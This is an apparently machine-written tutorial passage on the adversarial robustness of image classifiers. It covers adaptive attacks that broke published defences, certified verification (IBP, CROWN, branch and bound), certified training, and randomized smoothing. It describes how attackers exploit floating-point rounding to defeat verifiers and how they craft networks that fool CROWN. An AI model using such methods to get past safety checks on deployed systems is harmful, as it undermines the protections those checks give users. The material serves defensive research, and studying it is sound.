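AutoAttack now also issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because this suggests that the gradients are misleading. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this safeguard. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes in the image alter which values survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradients are of little use. Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one, accuracy fell further,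 from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Three other published defences on RobustBench have clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but their accuracies under attack are 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. For the first two, the accuracies originally reported under attack were 32.32% and 15.5%.

### When an adaptive attack is needed

AutoAttack is the same for every network, so a defence can withstand it without being robust. An adaptive attack is designed after studying the particular defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an attempt at one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although most of these defences had already been evaluated with an attempted adaptive attack.

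Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to defeat the thirteen defences. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting it. Some had chosen a loss that could reach its maximum at an input that was not an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could miss one. The attacks that worked were generally simpler than the designers' own, and stayed close to plain gradient search with a well-chosen loss. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

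The leaderboard has a more recent example. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that anyone can insert into a trained network. The operator sits before each activation function and blocks small variations of a feature around its average value. Within the blocked range its output does not change, so its gradient is zero, as on the flat part of the one-dimensional example. The researchers added it to the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained:

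| Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack, the MeanSparse operator appears to add about 1.6 points of robust accuracy, but the gain disappeared under a better attack that combined PGD with BPDA, the technique from 2018. This removes the evidence of an improvement but does not prove that the operator reduces robustness, because both figures are upper bounds and nobody knows how far either is from the true value. With another base network, the operator raised the AutoAttack figure from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the better attack lowered it to 68.94%. The leaderboard does not mark either MeanSparse entry as potentially unreliable, so its automatic warning cannot replace a person who studies the design.

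More recent work suggests that even familiar methods still have problems. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, the training method behind several leading networks, masked gradients at some settings. Also in 2025, Kassis and colleagues defeated defences that use a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, once they calculated the gradients correctly. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. This account is second-hand, comes from a single independent researcher, and does not give the size of the 16 improvements.

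Testing therefore requires an adaptive attack whenever a design breaks one of RobustBench's three rules, triggers the warning or adds a component that changes how gradients flow. AutoAttack is usually adequate for an ordinary network with plain adversarial training. Many researchers have attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and the three best attacks in Croce and colleagues' comparison were within 0.07 points of one another.

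### Where CIFAR-10 stands

The figures below are for a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. All but the last come from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| The same with early stopping (2020) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| WideResNet, 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
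| WideResNet, 300 million generated images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer (2025), not on the leaderboard | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was at the top of the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves on the vision transformer, the largest network they trained. They present the result as a gain of 3.9 points over a previous best of 71.07%, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.26 points. An independent test would make the result more convincing, especially because Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES.

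A score of 73.71% means that for at least 26.29% of test images, the network either misclassifies the original or has a known adversarial example. Out of 10,000 images, it misclassifies 632 unaltered, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 1,997. Some of these examples may no longer show the original class, as the study of the radius found. The attacks tried so far found no adversarial examples for the remaining 7,371 images, but some may exist.

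The average also understates what an adversary can do by choosing among images. In a random set of ten, there is about a 95% chance that the network fails on at least one, either unmodified or after a known change within the ball. A filter that relied on this network would offer almost no protection against someone who needs to get only one banned picture through.

### Checking a reported figure

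A reader can judge most published figures for attacked accuracy by checking the following:

- The report should state the dataset, the norm, the radius and the number of test images. With 10,000 images, sampling error alone is about 0.9 points either way for a score near 74%. With 1,000 images it is about 2.7, which is larger than most differences between leading networks.
- The attacker should have had full access to the network. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 86.0% on adversarial examples made for an ordinarily trained copy, but 45.8% when they attacked it directly.
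- AutoAttack or something stronger should have produced the figure. If the only attack was PGD, look for several random starts and evidence that more steps and starts no longer lower the result.
- If there were several attacks, an image should count as a success for the defence only if it survived all of them. Taking the average for each attack and reporting the lowest gives too high a figure.
- Accuracy should fall to zero as the radius grows. If it levels off above zero, the attack isn't working properly.
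- Any unusual component needs an adaptive attack, preferably by someone other than its designers. The report should describe what they tried, including the attempts that failed.
- Clean accuracy should appear beside the attacked figure, with a good ordinary network for comparison. *VanillaBench* reports that recent robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, but that it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.
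- The weights should be available for others to attack. A figure that has stood for years while many people tried to lower it deserves more trust than a new one that only its authors have tested.

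## Proving the condition by bounding the network's outputs

The ball may contain an adversarial example even if every attack tried so far has failed. A positive lower bound on the margin over the whole ball proves that it contains none, so every attack within the ball must fail, including those not yet invented. Masked gradients can't invalidate the bound, because computing it doesn't involve searching for adversarial examples. It is hard to find a bound that holds for the whole ball and is close enough to the true minimum margin to be positive.

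### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of these methods were designed for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take an "image" with only two values, x1 and x2, and a network with two ReLUs and the margin

margin = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.6.

At the point (1, 0), both ReLUs output 1 and the margin is 1.4. Wherever x1 is at least as large as |x2|, neither ReLU has a negative input, so x2 cancels out and the margin is 2x1 − 0.6. If x1 is positive but smaller than |x2|, only one ReLU is active and the margin is x1 + |x2| − 0.6, which is larger than 2x1 − 0.6. The lowest margin in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε up to 1 is therefore 1.4 − 2ε, reached at x1 = 1 − ε. The network is robust at (1, 0) for every radius below 0.7, and at ε = 0.5 the smallest margin is 0.4.

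Nobody can reason this way about a network with thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers follow fixed rules from one layer to the next.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest rule, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints c and can vary by r either way, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and can vary by |W|r either way, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the biases. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

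For the small network at ε = 0.5, it goes as follows:

1. x1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does x1 − x2.
3. Both ReLUs leave these ranges unchanged.
4. The margin is at least 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

The bound is valid but far below the true minimum of 0.4. The first sum reaches 0 only when x2 = −0.5 and the second only when x2 = 0.5, so they can't both be 0. IBP misses this because it tracks only the range of each sum and ignores that x2 enters them with opposite signs. For radii up to 0.5, its lower bound is 1.4 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.35, half the true radius. Between 0.35 and 0.7, the network is robust but IBP cannot prove it.

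The error builds up with depth, because each layer starts from the ranges that the previous one has already made too wide.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines instead of constants. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u:

- If l is zero or more, the ReLU outputs z, so both lines are z itself.
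- If u is zero or less, the output is 0.
- If z can have either sign, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the original input. One subtraction gives that function's minimum over the ball, as with the earlier linear classifier.

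At ε = 0.5 neither ReLU in the small network has a negative input, so the margin is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 0.6 = 2x1 − 0.6. The x2 terms cancel, and the bound is 0.4, the exact minimum. At larger radii the ReLU inputs can be negative, but bounding each ReLU from below by a line with slope 1 gives the same expression, so linear bounds certify this network up to ε = 0.7.

They are not always exact. If the network subtracts its first ReLU and has a different constant, its margin is

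margin = 1.6 − ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

At (1, 0) with ε = 0.75, both sums range from −0.5 to 2.5. The true minimum is 0.1, for example at (0.75, 0.75). IBP gives −0.9. Linear bounds give −0.15 if the lower line has slope 1, and −0.07 with the best possible slope. All three bounds are valid, but none proves that the network is robust.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can go further by splitting the problem. In the last example, it can consider separately the points where x1 + x2 is positive and those where it is not:

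- Where x1 + x2 is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x1 + x2. With a lower line of slope 1 for the second, the margin is at least 1.6 − 2x2, which is at least 0.1.
- Where x1 + x2 is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second can't be negative, so the margin is at least 1.6.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at this radius. The split removed the approximation for the first ReLU, which caused the error.

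Branch and bound repeats this step. It picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the problem into one part for each sign, bounds each part, drops the parts with a positive bound and splits the rest again. It stops when no parts remain or when it finds an adversarial example. Once every ReLU input in a part has a known sign, the network is linear there and the minimum can be computed exactly. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it settles every case given enough time. IBP and CROWN alone are sound but incomplete, because a negative bound doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

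Verification can take very long, since n undecided ReLUs can lead to 2^n parts. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Here the proposed solution is an adversarial example, which can be checked by running the network once.

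The problem is hard because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine such gates to test whether its input satisfies a long logical formula, with a few more units to penalise values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether any input pushes the output past a threshold could therefore also decide quickly whether a formula can be satisfied, the standard NP-complete problem.

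This limit concerns the worst case, and practical networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting on every ReLU would have produced up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, parts. Their method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows violations of ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits only when repairs fail. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

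The leading verifier is now α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Even so, ordinary adversarially trained networks remain out of reach. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained two seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks and ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image:

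| Radius | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

Attacks and proofs together show only that the second network's true robust accuracy is between 0% and about 42%. The network may be robust on most of the images on which the attacks fail, but its ReLUs interact in ways that prevent the verifier from proving this within ten minutes.

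### Training a network to be provable

Certified training tackles this by making the bound part of the training loss. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, and certified training minimises an upper bound. For each wrong class j, a method such as IBP computes a lower bound mⱼ on the correct class's score minus the score of j, and the loss is

ln(1 + sum over j of exp(−mⱼ)).

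This is the cross-entropy the network would have if every wrong class reached its worst bound at the same time. If it is below 0.69, the threshold from the discussion of adversarial training, every mⱼ must be positive. The image is then certified, because this loss is a true upper bound.

IBP certified only half the true radius of the small network, and its bounds can be weak for networks in general. But Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that training can adapt a network until the bounds are tight. For example, a network with the margin 2 × ReLU(x1) − 0.6 gives the same output as the small network wherever x1 is at least |x2|, and it has the same true radius of 0.7. IBP's bound is exact for this network because the margin does not rely on x2 cancelling out, so IBP certifies the full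 0.7. Training on IBP bounds favours networks of this kind.

Training with tighter bounds has in practice produced worse networks than training with looser ones, though one might expect the opposite. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to minimise.

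IBP training lowers clean accuracy because the network has to give up many useful combinations of features that intervals bound too loosely. Training also becomes unstable if it starts at the full radius, so Gowal and colleagues increased ε gradually from zero while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. CROWN-IBP, which produced the small CIFAR-10 network whose certified accuracy was close to its accuracy under attack, uses IBP for the inner layers and linear bounds for the last step.

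More recent methods mix the upper bound with an attack:

- SABR (2023) finds an adversarial point with PGD and runs IBP only on a small box near it, inside the ball.
- MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the loss at the PGD point and the IBP loss for the whole ball.

Suppose PGD ends at (0.5, 0) on the small network with ε = 0.5. SABR here uses a box of radius 0.1, centred at (0.6, 0) so that it fits inside the ball. MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.1.

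| Training method | Lowest margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.4 and −0.6 | 0.57 |
| SABR | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| IBP | −0.6 | 1.04 |

The true worst loss is 0.51. SABR and MTL-IBP penalise the network much less than IBP does for loose bounds, so the network can keep more of its accuracy. But neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss, because SABR's box covers only part of the ball and MTL-IBP's average gives most of its weight to an attack that may have missed the worst point. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a sound verifier has to check the full ball after training.

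The mixing weight matters a great deal. Melis and colleagues tried IBP weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a related method. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### How much certified training achieves

Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one version of each can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically over the settings of four methods, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark, for networks that no other setting beat on both measures. They used the same seven-layer design for every network and verified the selected ones with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

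Their appendix gives two selected settings for each method. The table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy, as clean accuracy / certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
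| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods. SABR tends to have the higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy. At 8/255 all four certified accuracies are within a point of each other, and plain IBP has the highest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Progress also seems to have stalled on MNIST at 0.3, where all four methods certify between 93% and 94% of images.

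Some of the progress reported at small radii also came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned older ones. CROWN-IBP's published results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were 71.52% clean accuracy and 53.97% certified accuracy. The search found settings that raised these to 76.78% and 59.86%, partly by restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss that later work had dropped.

At 8/255, the main obstacle is the networks themselves rather than weak verifiers. De Palma's best method there had an attacked accuracy of 36.40% and a certified accuracy of 35.05%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.35 points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit in this setting. SortNet, a different design that restricts how fast its outputs can change, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%. At 2/255, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy was about six points, so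 better verifiers could help more.

All the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test set, a common practice in the field that they call "clearly problematic". When they instead chose settings using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks did worse on the test set at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. If those networks trained only on the remaining images, the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. Tuning on the test set makes the certified share a poor estimate for new images, though it doesn't invalidate any individual proof.

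### Variation between training runs

A certificate belongs to one particular set of weights, and training the same network again with a different random seed produces different weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and tried to verify each on the same 100 test images. Clean accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the number of verified images varied enormously:

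| Radius | Mean share verified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The largest standard deviation for detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and conclude that such results are "likely unconvincing".

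That conclusion goes too far, because their networks had only ordinary training. The mean share of images verified falls from 82% at a radius of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so a seed that shifts the provable radius by only 0.001 changes whether a large share of the images can be verified. Networks trained for certification vary much less. Kaulen and colleagues retrained each of their selected settings with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. De Palma's averages over six runs on CIFAR-10 had 95% confidence intervals of at most half a point either way. Seed variation is therefore too small to explain gains of five points, but it could explain the differences at 8/255 in the table above. The finding matters more to anyone who verifies an ordinary network and later retrains it, since the old certificates do not apply to the new network and the share verified may be very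 different.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but almost impossible to certify. Two methods from 2026 therefore train certified networks to imitate adversarially trained ones, a technique called knowledge distillation.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the certified loss that pulls the student's internal features everywhere in the ball towards the teacher's features for the unmodified image. Averaged over six runs, distillation raised CIFAR-10 clean accuracy at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by about 2.6 points and certified accuracy by about 1.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

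Melis and colleagues instead train the student to imitate the teacher's class probabilities, and keep the IBP part of the loss separate. Their method, AD-CERT, certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. They report a lead of 5.40 points over CC-Dist in a direct comparison at 2/255, but most of that lead comes from a low score for CC-Dist. It certified 59.80% in their implementation, which used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and 64.43% in De Palma's own runs. The two groups' own results differ by less than a point.

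Distillation improves certified accuracy slightly, but careful tuning can matter more. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist reached 27.61% in De Palma's runs and AD-CERT reached 28.19%, while Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% using MTL-IBP without a teacher.

### What a certificate covers in use

A certificate applies to the ball around one input. If a verifier succeeds for 64% of the test images, a similar share of new images from the same source should be certifiable, but the system has to run the verifier on each one that needs a proof. New images have no labels, so these proofs can show only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, not that it is correct.

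A constant prediction within the ball is still useful against an adversary. Suppose an adversary alters an image by at most ε and the system receives only the altered version. If the system certifies a ball of radius ε around that version, the original lies inside the ball and must have the same prediction, so the adversary has not changed the outcome.

The adversary may still be able to prevent certification. The ball around the altered image can reach 2ε from the original, so robustness at ε around the original does not guarantee that the check will succeed. In the small network, (1, 0) is robust at ε = 0.4. An adversary can move the input to (0.6, 0), where the prediction is still correct but the robust radius is only 0.3. The check at 0.4 then fails, and a system that rejects uncertified inputs rejects this one. Ruling out such rejections requires provable robustness at 2ε around the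 original.

Verification time limits what a system can check as images arrive. IBP takes about as long as two runs of the network, whereas branch and bound can take minutes. Kaulen and colleagues recommend designing certified training to produce networks that are quick to verify, rather than using long time limits to gain a few more certificates. They found that cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change their comparison of methods, and reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

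### When rounding breaks the proof

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In the single precision that neural networks commonly use, (0.00000001 + 1) − 1 gives 0, because the first sum rounds to 1, while 0.00000001 + (1 − 1) gives 0.00000001. A network adds many thousands of terms, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders.

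Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these errors to defeat MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then looked for images that the verifier wrongly declared robust:

1. Start with an image that the verifier declares robust, and darken it until robustness is about to fail. A change in brightness of less than one part in ten million then separates "robust" from "not robust".
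2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is smallest. By construction, it is barely above zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that point, staying inside the ball, until rounding errors in the real network push the margin below zero.

The result is an adversarial example inside a ball that had been verified to contain none. Jia and Rinard constructed such examples for several standard implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs. They had to search separately for each implementation because the rounding errors differed.

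Jia and Rinard also considered an adversary who supplies the network itself, for example to a company that accepts outside models only if they pass verification. Such an adversary can choose the weights and architecture to make the rounding errors much more damaging. They built networks of this kind for which CROWN gave wrong results.

The first attack works only on an image whose smallest margin is almost exactly zero, and few images in a fixed test set are likely to meet that condition. It also relies on changes about 20,000 times smaller than one step of an 8-bit image, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would erase them. A published certified accuracy is therefore unlikely to be far wrong for this reason. But a certificate is supposed to hold against an adversary who can choose any input, and such an adversary can search for inputs with a near-zero margin.

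Verifiers also make numerical errors without anyone trying to cause them. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues, designed to expose floating-point problems, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong. They also report that in the 2025 verification competition, the same verification sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting a verifier's tolerances case by case can't solve the problem of floating-point error, and point to two sound remedies. One is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to allow for the largest rounding error in the deployed network. Some tools already do this for simple ways of computing a layer, but the faster methods in common use need their own error analysis. The other remedy is to use a quantised network, which computes with whole numbers and so avoids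 floating-point error. A verifier's code can contain mistakes too, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites work on a certifier that has been formally verified.

Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know which arithmetic the proof covers and whether the deployed network runs on the same software and hardware. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin leaves far more room for rounding error than one of 0.0000001, so it helps to publish the bounds along with the certification results.

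## Proving the condition with added noise or limited sensitivity

The bounds that a verifier computes layer by layer become looser as networks grow, and branch and bound is too slow to tighten them enough on large networks. Randomized smoothing uses only a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so it doesn't need to analyze the layers. Lipschitz networks limit in advance how fast their scores can change as the input changes, so the margin at a single point is enough for a proof.

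### The majority answer under noise

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and an image x with values from 0 to 1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier g gives the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Earlier work had shown that g is robust within some ℓ2 radius, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that these two probabilities can guarantee. The answer of g stays the same at every point closer to x than

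R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The formula also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. For example, if σ = 0.5, pA ≥ 0.9 and pB ≤ 0.1, these bounds give a radius of 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To see why it holds, suppose that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the rest "dog". If an adversary moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Nobody knows which tenth of the cloud f labels "dog", so the proof assumes the worst case, where it is the tenth furthest in the direction of δ. Those points gain the most probability when the cloud moves that way. In that case, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat, at right angles to δ, and 1.28σ from x. After the move, it is 1.28σ − ‖δ‖ from the centre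 of the cloud. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this distance is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ is below 1.28σ = 0.64.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design and can itself have adversarial examples inside the ball. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without more information about f, because for any δ longer than this radius, the flat-boundary classifier just described has the same pA and pB but its majority answer changes.

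Smoothing can use random noise to prove a worst-case guarantee, even though random tests miss almost every adversarial example. It works because the noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 28, about 43 times the radius of 0.64.

### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

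1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears. (Reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had been lucky.)
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus this bound as the upper bound on pB.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius, which simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

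If the classifier labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the lower bound is about 0.900 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is again 0.64.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 samples get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million samples with the same label would raise the radius to only about 4.3σ. In practice, a much larger radius needs more noise, which makes the image harder to recognise.

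An ordinary network classifies such noisy images poorly because it wasn't trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise of the same σ. On one consumer graphics card, each certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Smoothing was then the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet.

### What the certificate guarantees

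The certificate applies only to g, so anyone who deploys f alone gets no protection from it. Deploying g means running f on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction. A few copies are enough when the vote has a clear winner, and the procedure abstains when the vote is close. In one of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the procedure took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

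An adversary can make abstentions much more common, because just inside the certified radius there may be a point where the correct class gets barely more than half the votes. The exact majority vote is still correct at that point, but the margin is too small for a sample of ordinary size to confirm.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the sample may have been unusually favourable. In a test set of 10,000 images, the procedure would wrongly certify at most ten on average. Certified accuracy from smoothing is therefore a very slightly uncertain lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas a sound verifier gives a strict one.

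### The limit in the ℓ∞ norm

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by r produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length r√3072, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ changes up to 0.64/√3072 ≈ 0.0115, just under 3/255. In d dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of R gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. Smoothing with Gaussian noise cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ radius from pA and pB alone, because the set of perturbations it can certify from them is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

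Covering a perturbation of 8/255 requires an R of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph. With 100,000 samples, an R of 12.2 requires σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues point out that images at higher resolution stay recognisable under more noise, so the ImageNet figure is less severe than it looks. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels would shrink the photograph to 32 by 32 and reduce the noise from 3.2 to 0.46, the same minimum as for CIFAR-10. Resolution alone therefore does not make the ℓ∞ problem harder, but the problem is already hard at 32 by 32, because at σ = 0.46 the network would have to give the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies.

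Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, changing the distribution does not remove the factor of √d if each value still gets independent noise. An ℓ∞ change can shift every value at once, and each shifted value makes noisy copies of the original input easier to tell apart from noisy copies of the changed one. To keep the two distributions of copies overlapping, the noise on each value has to grow at least about as fast as √d.

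### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced placing a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which removes the need to train a classifier on noisy images. The same proof applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier f.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a published diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise at many levels, so they only had to select the level that matches σ. For ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, and trained neither. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues, as clean accuracy / certified accuracy:

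| ℓ2 radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% / 49% | 82.8% / 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 57% / 37% | 77.1% / 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 57% / 19% | 60.0% / 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 44% / 12% | 60.0% / 13.1% |

The advantage disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, earlier methods that trained a classifier for noise from the start had reached certified accuracy of up to 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image and can belong to another class. A single denoising step worked better than the usual process of many random steps, which gave sharper pictures that were less faithful to the original.

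Their classifiers were also trained on more images than the earlier ones, which accounts for part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached a certified accuracy of 55.7%. Further training on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method without extra data. Some improvement therefore remains without extra data, but it is smaller than it appears from the ImageNet figures.

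Certification also takes a lot of computation. At the reported speed on a data-centre chip, the 100,000 samples for one CIFAR-10 certificate take about two minutes. An ImageNet certificate takes at least about eight minutes, even with only 10,000 samples. The 71.1% result comes from 1,000 ImageNet images, so it has a sampling error of nearly three percentage points either way.

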